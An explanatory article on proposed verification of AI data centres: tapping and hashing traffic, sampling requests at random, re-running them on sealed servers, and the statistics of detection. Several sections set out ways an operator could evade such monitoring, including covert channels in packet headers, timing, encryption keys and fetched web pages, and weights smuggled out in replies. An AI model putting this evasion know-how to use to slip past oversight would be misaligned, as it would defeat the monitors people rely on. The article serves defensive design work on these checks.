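# Checking AI data centres by re-running randomly sampled traffic on a sealed server

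## What is being checked, and why re-run a sample?

Verification by recomputation is a proposed method for checking what an AI data centre runs without reading its users' data. The operator, which owns and runs the data centre, keeps a record of the requests its machines answer. The verifier, the party that wants evidence, picks a few of those requests at random, and a sealed machine runs them again on the AI model the operator has declared. The verifier then learns whether the new output matches the recorded one, but its inspectors never see the requests. Researchers have developed the method mainly for international agreements on AI. As of December 2026, it consists of designs on paper and prototypes of some parts, and no working inspection regime uses it.

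### Checking without reading

Suppose two governments agree to run only AI models that have passed certain safety tests. Each gives something up by complying and has reason to fear that the other will cheat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. If so, the lack of a credible check can prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise want.

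Large data centres are comparatively good places to check AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing resources are measurable and that few companies have enough of them to matter. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects mobile AI-enabled devices to be far more difficult, because detailed rules for sensitive uses such as weapons face severe political obstacles there.

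The evidence is hard to inspect because a data centre's traffic contains private conversations, companies' source code and possibly government business. The machines also hold the model, which may be the operator's most valuable secret. Encryption protects the traffic on its way in and out, so an inspector who copies it from the cable can't read it without the decryption keys, and those keys would expose all of it.

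Cankaya designs for the worst version of this conflict in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, where a usable check has to hold up against both sides. The operator is a government acting with all its domestic companies, and it wants to break the rules in secret. The verifier is a rival government acting with its own companies, and it wants to use the inspection to steal models, code and training data.

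Coarser measurements would avoid some of the problem. The United Nations brief lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Cankaya objects that such totals reveal little about compliance with finer rules, such as a requirement that operators run only models on an approved list. Two models of the same size can use the same number of chips and the same amount of electricity even if only one has passed its tests.

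### Models, traffic and commitments

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts the weights, and inference means running the finished model to produce an output from an input. The input is a prompt, such as "Translate 'good morning' into French". Software first splits the prompt into tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, so "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". The model then produces its reply one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often using random numbers.

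Recomputation depends on being able to generate the same reply again. The same weights, prompt, settings and random numbers should give the same reply, apart from small rounding differences between runs. A different model will usually drift away from the recorded reply after some number of tokens. A one-word answer is therefore weak evidence, since almost any model will name Paris as the capital of France. Several hundred tokens of ordinary prose are much harder to reproduce by accident.

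Encryption in transit scrambles messages between the user and the data centre. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable without altering it, can still record the scrambled bytes. The designs use hashes to make any later change to that record detectable without handing the record over. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. For example, the common function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. With a sound hash function, it is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

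A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, much as a sealed envelope fixes a bid in an auction before anyone opens it. An operator who hands over the hash of Monday's traffic cannot present altered traffic on Friday, because the altered version would have a different hash. The verifier, meanwhile, holds a string of characters that does not display the traffic. (For short and guessable messages a bare hash is not enough, since anyone can hash a list of guesses and compare. Mixing in a secret random number solves this.)

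### The idea, and the case for sampling

Cankaya summarises the proposal as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Devices on the data centre's cables turn all traffic into commitments, which the verifier stores. Later the verifier picks some commitments at random and issues a challenge, a demand that the operator supply the data behind them. The operator enters that data into a sealed environment, where a recomputation server checks it against the commitments and runs the requests again on the declared model, and only the verdict leaves the environment.

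Because the commitments come before the random choice, every request has to be able to survive a re-run, and the operator cannot repair the record once the challenge arrives. An operator who knew in advance which requests would be checked could run those honestly and do as it liked with the rest.

Sampling keeps the cost down, because re-running every request would take roughly as much computing power as serving the requests did, and so require a second data centre to check the first. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and preferably less than 1%. Cankaya also estimates that even sparse sampling would involve screening millions of pieces of work a day, too many for human inspectors to handle the routine screening.

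The argument that a sample is enough rests on an assumption about the cheater. Cankaya borrows it from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, whose "covert adversary" is willing to cheat but badly wants to avoid exposure. Cheating does not pay for such a party when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of exposure and *G* the expected gain. If exposure would cost a state fifty times what it hopes to gain, a detection chance of anything above 2% is a deterrent. A state that no longer cares about exposure falls outside the argument, though such a state could also simply expel the inspectors.

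The inequality leaves out the difficulty of telling why a mismatch occurred. Fraud can cause one, but so can a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. Deterrence weakens if operators can plausibly blame every mismatch on a malfunction, because exposure then does them less harm. But if verifiers treat every malfunction as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand for its typical errors and agreeing in advance on a procedure of step-by-step disclosure that ends in a finding of either malfunction or malice. The content of that procedure is still undecided, and it is at least partly a political question.

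### Which claims, and between whom

The literature focuses on two claims. The first is that a given output came from the declared model. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification prototypes, gives the example of a company that wants to prove that the model it uses for its own AI research is the one that passed certain evaluations. Recomputation tests this claim fairly directly. The server loads the declared weights, runs the prompt and compares the result with the original output.

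The other claim is that the machines serve inference and do no training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that checking this claim could support a coordinated global pause on training while existing models stay in use. Recomputation tests this claim less directly. A training run produces new weights, which have to leave over a cable to be useful outside the machines that made them. If declared inference accounts for all the outgoing traffic, that traffic contains no new weights. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, aim to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of undisclosed work out through the monitored wires.

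Baker and colleagues separate the declared uses of computing power, which a verifier must confirm, from undeclared uses, which a verifier must rule out. Undeclared uses can take place in a known data centre or a hidden one. Re-running a sample confirms declarations. If every cable is tapped, it also helps rule out undeclared work in a known data centre, but it would miss work whose results stay inside the machines, so several designs add other measures. It does not help with hidden data centres.

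Cankaya would also like to catch approved models in forbidden uses, such as fraud, covert influence campaigns or help with weapons of mass destruction. A match can't reveal these uses, because a fraudulent email written by an approved model will reproduce perfectly. Software inside the sealed environment would have to examine the decrypted text and classify its purpose, which is much more intrusive and error-prone than comparing two strings of tokens.

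Most of the designs treat rival states, who are the hardest users to satisfy, as the standard case. Baker and colleagues note that verification would also help domestic regulators check companies. They also suggest that if the United States could check how its exported AI chips are used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

In the commercial version, a customer checks a cloud provider. A provider that hosts someone else's model has an incentive to save money by running it at lower numerical precision, and it could also add hidden instructions before the customer's prompts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider records and hashes its work in blocks. The customer then re-runs chosen blocks inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor designed to keep out even the machine's owner. Matching hashes show that nobody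 has tampered with the record, and numerical agreement within a tolerance shows that the computation was correct. A customer may trust the processor's maker, but Cankaya assumes that rival states will not, which explains much of the added complexity in the international designs.

### The proposals so far

Baker and colleagues' July 2025 overview, based on the literature and 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. One layer combines partial re-execution with analogue sensors. Physically secured chips would re-run parts of the declared work, while instruments such as power meters would help to establish whether the data centre did any undeclared work. Network taps form a separate layer. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem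 they identified, but they judge that cheaters could probably get round the chip-based and device-based layers until research advances substantially. They list detecting code and data built specifically to fool a partial re-run as an open problem.

More concrete engineering followed in 2026. In April, Cankaya concluded in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps are most practical on the links between a data centre and the outside world, because those links carry far less data than the ones between machines inside. In June, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues specified a gateway device for such links. On 23 June, Cankaya published a reference design, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which combines taps, commitments, random challenges and sealed re-execution in one system that operators could add to existing hardware. Cankaya calls it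 a working draft and invites specialists to point out its flaws.

The proposal with the widest audience is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. The forecasting group, which also produced the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, presents the new one as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario centres on a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the two countries would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. The monitoring technology, according to the same article, is one to two years from being ready.

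A technical supplement called the Verification Plan recommends inference-only verification first and verified training later. Operators would physically remove the fast "backend" network, which links racks of chips and carries most of the data exchanged in training, but keep the slower "frontend" network, which carries prompts and replies. Taps would record what enters and leaves the racks. A replay server would then use the recorded incoming traffic, approved weights and approved inference code to recompute a fraction of the outgoing traffic and check that the packets are correct. Periodic memory wipes would clear anything else that had built up in the machines. The supplement also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything more, but says they currently require too much computation.

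In the *Plan A* scenario, all AI research is public, so the replay server would have fewer trade secrets to protect than the one in Cankaya's design, although users' prompts would be just as sensitive. Readers of the announcement questioned how much inspecting large data centres can achieve. One argued that researchers may discover a training method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, in which case the training that matters could happen outside the monitored buildings. The plan includes measures to slow such discoveries, but recomputation is not one of them.

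The AI Futures Project wrote the day after the release that parts of the inference-only equipment were in progress and that more work was needed. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Lui, writing on 1 December 2026, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into the inference-only approach. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey published the same day by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, and would need the verification tools to switch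 the machines on again.

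## How does a sampled request get from the network cable to a verdict?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a rental contract and gets a 300-token reply. In the reference design by Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the check on that reply has two phases, which may be months apart. While the model answers, equipment on the cable fixes a record of all passing traffic, without singling out any request. If that part of the record is later challenged, the operator must bring the corresponding data into the sealed environment, where machines run the request again.

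The protocol depends on the operator being physically unable to communicate with the chips that answer the user except over the tapped link. These chips, perhaps a few hundred, sit in a closed unit. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* requires that all or almost all communication with the AI chips go over the tapped link. A spare cable or a hidden radio would let results leave unrecorded. Guards, inspections and sensors have to prevent this, and everything below assumes that they do.

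### Recording the traffic

The user's question enters the unit as a series of packets, each with a header that holds delivery information and a payload that holds the content. The reply leaves over the same link, usually one or a few tokens at a time, in a text format called JSON. That link also carries other users' conversations, files, administrators' login sessions and the messages that distribute work among the machines.

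The tap cannot distinguish these, as Cankaya intends. Its fixed circuits parse packets only far enough to find the payloads, without interpreting their content. The tap has no software to attack, and it outputs only a stream of hashes that the operator can check.

The tap gathers packets into groups and computes one hash per group. The two sides must agree on the group size in advance. Cankaya and colleagues note that one hash per packet would take the most storage but require very little recomputation per challenge, whereas a single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage but require re-running the month to check it. Very small groups also endanger secrecy, because the verifier can guess short messages. A packet with one token in a predictable wrapper has only about 200,000 possible contents, one for each token in a model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend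 at least ten tokens per message, or hashes that cover many packets at once.

The tap sends the hashes over an optical fibre, where a splitter gives the operator an identical copy of the signal. Both sides store what they receive. Since the operator also has the original traffic, it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. In an earlier version, described in Cankaya's research note on taps, the tap attached a timestamp to each hash. The reference design instead has each side record when a hash arrives, because nobody can verify the last digits of a very precise timestamp, and a malicious tap could hide data in them.

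An operator could try to drop inconvenient hashes before they reach the verifier. A gap in the stream would be noticeable, and Cankaya suggests that the taps could also sign running summaries of everything they have hashed, which would later reveal a missing entry.

The operator must keep the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate an upper bound of 1,260 petabytes a year, assuming every token travels in its own 200-byte message. Sending several tokens per message and compressing the archive could reduce this by orders of magnitude. The operator could also store less and regenerate the traffic on demand, but this needs specially written software. Ordinary networking software may split the same reply into packets differently on each run, which would change the hashes.

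### The manifest

A hash does not show whether the packets behind it held a chat reply or a file download, or where one reply ends and another begins. The operator supplies this information in a manifest. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. Two prompts produce replies of 120 and 70 tokens. If the replies leave one after the other, the manifest has to contain the following:

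| Hash | Packets covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 1–150 | all 120 tokens of reply 1; tokens 1–30 of reply 2 |
| *h*₂ | 151–300 | tokens 31–70 of reply 2; later traffic |

When the verifier challenges *h*₁, the operator looks up the entry and supplies both prompts and both replies. On a busy link, the packets of many replies interleave, so one challenged hash can cover fragments of many requests.

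Cankaya distinguishes two versions of the manifest. The private version contains the tokens and technical details, and goes only into the sealed environment. The operator may also give the verifier a public version with coarse labels such as "prompt completion" or "file download". Without labels, the verifier has to challenge intervals long enough to be sure of catching complete files.

The verifier does not have to trust the labels, because the checking machines later compare them with the data. However, false labels could still distort which traffic gets sampled. If a verifier challenged only traffic labelled as chat replies, a cheating operator would label its forbidden traffic as something else. At least some challenges therefore have to ignore the labels.

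The operator writes the manifest, which includes the settings of each run, during the recording phase. The timing matters because an operator who could choose those settings after a challenge might try many combinations until one happened to reproduce a short false output.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Payload hashes do not cover packet headers or timing, so an operator could smuggle results out of the unit by hiding them in either. Cankaya and colleagues specify a Secure Gateway Device that combines the hashing tap with an "active warden", a component that rewrites traffic as it passes through.

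Headers contain several values that the sender can choose freely. One is the port number, which tells a computer which program a packet belongs to. When a data centre opens a connection, it typically picks a port from a range of about 28,000, so its choice can convey almost 15 hidden bits. At 1,000 connections a second, one hidden bit per connection adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The warden replaces the port numbers with random ones and keeps a table of the originals so that replies still reach the right program. It does the same with the starting numbers that computers use to keep packets in order, and it sets unused padding to zero.

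The replacement values have to be random, even though a fixed rule would be easier to check, because outsiders can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. But if either party picked the values, it could use that choice to hide messages of its own.

Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a commit-and-reveal coin flip. Say the parties need a number from 0 to 15. The operator's device picks 11, which is 1011 in binary, and the verifier's device picks 6, which is 0110. Each device sends the other a commitment, the hash of its number together with a long random string that prevents guessing. Only when both commitments have arrived do the devices reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks that the other's reveal matches its commitment. They then combine the numbers with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree:

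1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101, or 13.

If at least one party picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the reveal, every result is equally likely, whatever the other party does. Without the commitments, whoever went second could choose the result. For example, an operator who had already seen 0110 and wanted 13 would answer 1011. In the gateway, the devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in strict order, so packets don't wait for a new number to be generated. Both parties watch the outgoing traffic through splitters and confirm that the warden used the agreed values.

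The gateway also holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes any message encoded in the gaps between them. The order of the packets is harder to deal with, because the operator controls every outgoing connection and can interleave them in a pattern that encodes data, potentially at a high rate. Cankaya and colleagues propose giving each connection a fixed number of packets per time window and a fixed place in the order. The operator could still signal by opening and closing connections, but at a much lower rate.

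The operator also needs protection, because the verifier's hash processor may handle readable customer data. A sabotaged processor could send correct hashes while encoding secrets in their timing or in the properties of the light. A device under the operator's control therefore receives the hashes and retransmits them with its own timing. This device could tamper with the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the verifier's processor for comparison. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but neither has to trust the other's chips. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics to sabotage.

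### When the traffic is encrypted

The tap's position determines whether it records encrypted or readable traffic. Traffic between users and AI companies is normally encrypted with TLS, the web's standard encryption, until one of the company's machines decrypts it. According to Cankaya's research note, this usually happens at the provider's sites closer to the users, so traffic often reaches the data centre in readable form. Cankaya and colleagues instead describe traffic that arrives encrypted and passes through a decrypting gateway inside the building. They place their device just behind this gateway, where it hashes readable payloads. Companies may well differ in where they decrypt traffic.

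If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the tap hashes ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data. The operator then stores each session's keys with its records, and the sealed environment uses them to decrypt the challenged traffic after the session has ended. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes an architecture whose commitments cover encrypted traffic from the start. This benefits the operator because the verifier's device on the cable never handles readable text.

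Trusted execution environments are a problem for this approach because they hide the keys even from the machine's owner. If the keys disappear at the end of a session, nobody can decrypt the record. Baker and colleagues suggest limited disclosure of keys, confined to chips the operator oversees, where the hardware allows it. Otherwise, operators would have to do without trusted execution environments in normal use.

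Commitments to ciphertext also need a safeguard to ensure that the ciphertext can decrypt to only one text. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the standard requirement that a commitment be binding, meaning that nobody can open it to a different value. A hash of ciphertext binds the operator to the ciphertext, but not necessarily to the text it encrypts, which the verifier wants to check. If a second key turned the same ciphertext into a different text, the operator could send out forbidden material and later "decrypt" the record into an innocent reply.

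A toy cipher that XORs a message with a key of the same length shows the danger. The ciphertext 1011 decrypts to 1101 under the key 0110, and to 0111 under the key 1100. For every four-bit message, there is a key that decrypts 1011 to that message.

Real ciphers stretch a short key into a long stream of pseudo-random bits, which leaves a forger much less freedom. But the trick is still possible with AES-GCM, one of the ciphers that TLS uses. Cryptographers have built ciphertexts that pass its integrity check under two different keys. At each position, the forger can control the text under only one key, and the text under the other is gibberish. A long chat reply in ordinary prose is therefore very hard to forge this way. Images and other file formats that tolerate stretches of junk are easier to forge.

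Key-committing encryption closes the gap by ensuring that a ciphertext decrypts validly under only one key, and so to only one plaintext. The operator can instead send a hash of each session key over the tapped link before using the key, which gives the same protection.

Cankaya and colleagues raise the related worry that an operator who chooses its own keys can hide messages in them. They suggest that the parties might generate the keys by coin flip. That would also fix each key in advance, but the verifier's number generator would then hold the keys, so the operator would have to watch the generator's outputs as closely as the hash processor's.

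TLSNotary, a protocol for proving to a third party what passed between a user and a website, binds the user to the text more directly. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes how a notary takes part in the encryption without learning the message. The notary prepares two random strings for each bit of the message, one for 0 and one for 1. The user receives only the strings that match the real message and commits to a hash of them, so claiming a different message later would require strings the user never received. Using this protocol for all of a data centre's traffic would probably be far more work than committing to the keys.

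### Choosing the sample

The operator has to hand over hashes of its traffic before the verifier chooses which requests to check. Otherwise, it could still substitute a reply after the traffic has passed. For example, the operator could have answered the question about the rental contract with a forbidden model. On learning that the verifier wants to check this request, it could put the same question to the approved model, file the new reply as the original and hash that. The re-run would then match the filed reply. If the verifier already holds the hash of the real traffic, it can detect the substitution because the new reply does not match that hash.

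The operator must also be unable to predict which traffic the verifier will sample. If the verifier's random-number generator is faulty, or if it always samples the busiest hours, it will never check some of the traffic. The operator can cheat there without risk, however many samples the verifier takes elsewhere. When the choice is unpredictable, the chance of detection depends on the number of samples.

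On the fastest links inside a data centre, the random choice may have to happen at the tap. Baker and colleagues calculate that the full traffic from one such tap would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, so they propose that these taps log only random samples. The operator must then be unable to predict which data the tap will log.

In Cankaya's design, the verifier alone picks the sample, using its own random number generator, which it can trust. The operator may object that the verifier could target a particular customer or the weeks before a product launch. A coin flip like the one in the gateway could meet this objection. The two parties would jointly generate a number that neither could steer, and use it to pick an entry from the list of stored hashes.

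The coin flip has a known weakness because the party that reveals last learns the result before the other does. An operator who saw that the draw had selected incriminating traffic could claim that its device had crashed instead of revealing. The rules would have to treat a refusal to reveal like a refusal to hand over data.

The verifier can issue challenges for as long as the hashes and the operator's records exist. Cankaya considers this a deterrent in itself, because a cheater has to fool software that hasn't been written yet.

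### From challenge to verdict

The challenge enters the sealed environment over a one-way optical link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. The operator monitors the link through splitters to check that no signal travels backwards.

The operator then delivers the recorded traffic, the matching entries of the private manifest and the settings of the original run. The settings include the exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips shared the work and the batch size (the number of requests the chips processed together). Cankaya (2026) demonstrates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a re-run with the right information can reproduce the original down to the last bit. Other designs allow for small numerical differences.

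Several machines now do the same work in parallel. Each party relies on its own trusted computing base, the hardware and software that have to work correctly for its guarantee to hold. Cankaya recommends at least three, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each of them goes through the following steps:

1. It hashes the delivered traffic and compares the results with the challenged hashes.
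2. It reassembles the packets into prompts and replies and checks them against the manifest.
3. It runs the declared model on the prompt under the declared settings and compares the new output with the recorded one.
4. It screens the work against the agreed rules, for instance whether the model is on the approved list.

For the rental contract, each machine recovers the question and the 300-token reply, has the declared model answer the question again, and compares the two replies. The machines then compare their verdicts and release a result only if the verdicts agree. The message with the result travels over a fibre with the same kind of splitters and re-timing as the fibre that carries the hashes. If everything is in order, the message can contain only the challenged hashes. If the machines find a violation, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

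Cankaya and colleagues sketch a stricter comparison, in which the facility regenerates the exact stream of packets from the prompts, hashes it and compares the result with the original hash. A match accounts for every bit of the hashed payloads, but even a harmless rounding difference would change the hash and cause a mismatch. Cankaya's sequence hashes the stored traffic and compares the outputs in a separate step, which lets the parties decide how closely a re-run must match the original.

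### Requests that depend on outside inputs

Many chatbots search the web. To answer the question about the contract, for example, the model might look up current tenancy law. A sealed server has no web connection, and the page the model found may have changed since the original run. The re-run therefore has to use the page as the model received it.

If the search takes place outside the unit, the model's query and the returned page both cross the tapped link, so both end up in the record. The manifest has to connect them to the user's request and show where in the reply the page arrived. The server runs the model up to the query, checks that the query matches the recorded one, inserts the recorded page and continues.

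Under the general rule in Cankaya's research note, the incoming traffic and the declared state of the machines must together explain everything that goes out. For a chatbot, the declared state may include earlier conversations, uploaded files and standing instructions from the company. A tool that runs inside the unit, such as a program that executes code, sends nothing past the tap, so the server also has to rerun that tool with the same files. If the tool's result depends on the clock or on random numbers, the operator has to record those values too.

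A re-run cannot reproduce some outgoing data, such as a chip's temperature or a timestamp accurate to the nanosecond, and an operator could hide information in these readings. To limit this, Cankaya proposes rigid formats, less frequent reports and summaries in place of raw values. It is unclear how much these measures can achieve. Much of the traffic on a frontend link has nothing to do with running models, and in the reference design Cankaya asks engineers how feasible it is to require that incoming traffic explain all of it.

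A recorded input also proves only that the data arrived. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on messages hidden in prompts or other incoming content, because users can write whatever they like. An operator could put instructions on its own web page and have the model fetch the page, and the re-run would still match.

### When a check fails

Cankaya lists three conditions that end a check early. Two of them are that the operator can't produce the data behind a hash and that the data doesn't match the hash. In either case, the operator fails the challenge outright. This is strict on an honest operator whose disk has broken, so operators would need to keep backup copies, but a more lenient rule would encourage cheaters to delete incriminating data.

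If the data matches its hash but the re-run produces a different output, the operator may have declared false settings or run a different model. A malfunction could have the same effect, so Cankaya calls for an investigation.

Finally, if the checking machines disagree, no verdict leaves the sealed environment, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. A party could block a verdict on purpose by having its machine return a wrong answer. Each deliberate fault can leak one bit to the verifier, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before becoming suspicious.

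## How many samples are enough?

Suppose an operator secretly answers one request in a hundred with a forbidden model. One random check has a 99% chance of missing this. Two checks both miss it with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and 300 checks all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, if a share *p* of the requests breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one of them is

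1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Even if all *n* checks come back clean, some cheating could still be going on. The usual upper limit is the fraction of cheating traffic, *p*, at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A hundred operations without a complication, for example, rule out only a complication rate above about 3%. For re-run requests, the two formulas give these figures:

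| Checks | A clean result rules out a violating share above | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share | Chance of catching a 0.01% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.99% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.99% | 99.995% | 63% |

Cankaya concludes that checking becomes statistically useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. The 95% confidence level means that an operator cheating above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean result. It is not the probability that the operator complied. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) similarly warns plant inspectors that sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level.

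### A small share of a large number

The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre. If 0.1% of requests break the rules, 3,000 random checks will catch at least one with 95% probability, whether the site answers a million requests a day or ten billion. A large site therefore needs to check only a tiny fraction of its traffic. However, the checks only limit the share of requests that could break the rules undetected, and 0.1% of ten billion is still ten million requests a day.

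Cankaya assumes a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 1.7 × 10¹⁰ requests a day. After 10,000 clean checks, 0.03% of requests could still be violations, or about five million a day. Any particular request has about a one in 1.7 million chance of being sampled.

More days of checking lower the bound on the share of requests that are forbidden, but not the bound on their total number. Thirty clean days at 10,000 checks a day lower the bound on the share to 0.001%, which is again about five million requests over the whole month. The bound on the total depends only on the sampling rate. If the verifier re-runs one request in *R*, an operator can make about 3*R* forbidden requests, over any length of time, before the chance of escaping detection falls to 5%.

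*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) shows the same effect in audits of private datasets. A 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of ten bad items, whether the set holds 1,000 items or 10,000. If there is only one bad item, the chance falls to 10%. To keep the same chance of catching a fixed number of violations, the verifier therefore has to sample the same fraction of the traffic, however much traffic there is. On Cankaya's figures, the verifier would need about 12 million checks for a 50% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 forbidden requests.

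Whether five million requests matter depends on their use. They might be too few to build a competing model but far more than enough to plan a cyberattack. Nuclear inspectors start with the amount that would matter. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency sets its sample sizes by the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. AI verification has no agreed equivalent, and Cankaya lists how much covert use would matter as an open question.

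### How much a small server can re-run

A recomputation server with 1% of the site's computing power could re-run 1% of the work if it were as efficient as the machines it checks. It will probably be less efficient, for example because it has to imitate the arithmetic of the original chips on different hardware. If each re-run takes ten times as much computation as the original run, the server can re-run only 0.1% of the work.

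On Cankaya's figures, that is 17 million requests a day. An operator could make about 3,000 forbidden requests before its chance of escaping detection fell to 5%, compared with five million at 10,000 checks a day. If the 1% has to cover separate machines for the operator, the verifier and a third party, each repeating the same work, the sampling rate drops to about one in 3,000.

A programme of 10,000 checks a day would need hardly any hardware. Each of the 200,000 chips answers about 85,000 requests a day, so if re-running a request takes ten times as much compute as answering it, one chip could re-run 8,500 a day. Three parties each running 10,000 checks would need about four chips in total. Larger models need more compute for each re-run, but the site also answers fewer requests, so a server 1% the size of the site can still check the same fraction of them. If re-running takes this little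 compute, errors in the checks are more likely than hardware to limit sampling.

### Missed violations and false alarms

The formula so far takes every check on a violating request to be successful. If a check catches a violation only with probability *s*, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ,

and the bound after a clean audit becomes 3/(*ns*). With 3,000 checks and a violating share of 0.1%, for instance, reducing *s* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of detection from 95% to 78%. Doubling the number of checks makes up the difference.

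More checks, however, cannot reveal a kind of cheating that the check always misses. If a forbidden use of an approved model passes every comparison, for example, *s* is zero for that use. An operator who knows how the check works will choose the kind of cheating it is worst at catching, so an average of *s* over many kinds overstates how well the check will work.

Checks can also fail honest outputs because of rounding differences or faulty hardware. If a fraction *f* of honest outputs fail, *n* checks produce about *nf* false alarms. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a detector for model weights hidden in ordinary replies. MATS, a research programme that three of them took part in, reports that the detector reached a false-positive rate of 0.01% on a 30-billion-parameter model.

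The effect of such a rate depends on whether it is measured per reply or per token. If 0.01% of honest replies failed, 10,000 checks a day would raise about one false alarm a day. If 0.01% of honest tokens failed and one failed token were enough to fail a reply, about 3% of 300-token replies would fail, raising about 300 false alarms a day.

Even one false alarm a day would be a problem. Suppose the verifier checks 10,000 replies a day, one in 10,000 breaks the rules, and the check catches every violation it examines. Real and false alarms would then be equally common, so any given alarm would have a 50% chance of being false. The verifier could watch the monthly total instead, but with 30 false alarms expected, the count would typically vary by five or six by chance. An operator whose violations added three alarms a month would not stand out.

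The detection formula therefore applies only if the parties can find out which alarms are real. They can repeat a failed re-run to see whether the mismatch persists, but beyond that they would have to investigate, which means giving up some secrecy. At 17 million checks a day, a false-alarm rate (*f*) of 0.01% per reply would produce 1,700 false alarms a day. To limit them to one a month at that volume, *f* would have to be about two in a billion.

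Rates that low are conceivable only with bit-exact re-runs, which Cankaya demonstrated for four types of NVIDIA chip. *f* would then depend only on faults and mistakes in the records.

### What counts as one sample

A sample can be a whole request, a group of packets or a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers, which produces one token of a reply). Cankaya favours smaller units because they take less compute to re-run and can be just as informative.

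Re-running ten 300-token replies takes about 3,000 forward passes. The same number of passes could check one token from each of 3,000 different replies, leaving aside the work of loading the text before each token. If a forbidden model wrote 1% of all replies, a sample of ten whole replies has only a 10% chance of including one of them. A single token is much weaker evidence than a whole reply, but even if the forbidden model's choice of token stands out only one time in ten, checking 3,000 tokens has a 95% chance of detecting the model.

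This advantage exists because violations come in clusters, since a forbidden model writes every token of its replies. If the operator instead alters one token in 1% of replies to hide a message, and a check always notices an altered token that it examines, both methods have about a 10% chance of detecting the change. The benefit is smaller in practice because the server has to process the preceding text before it can repeat a late step.

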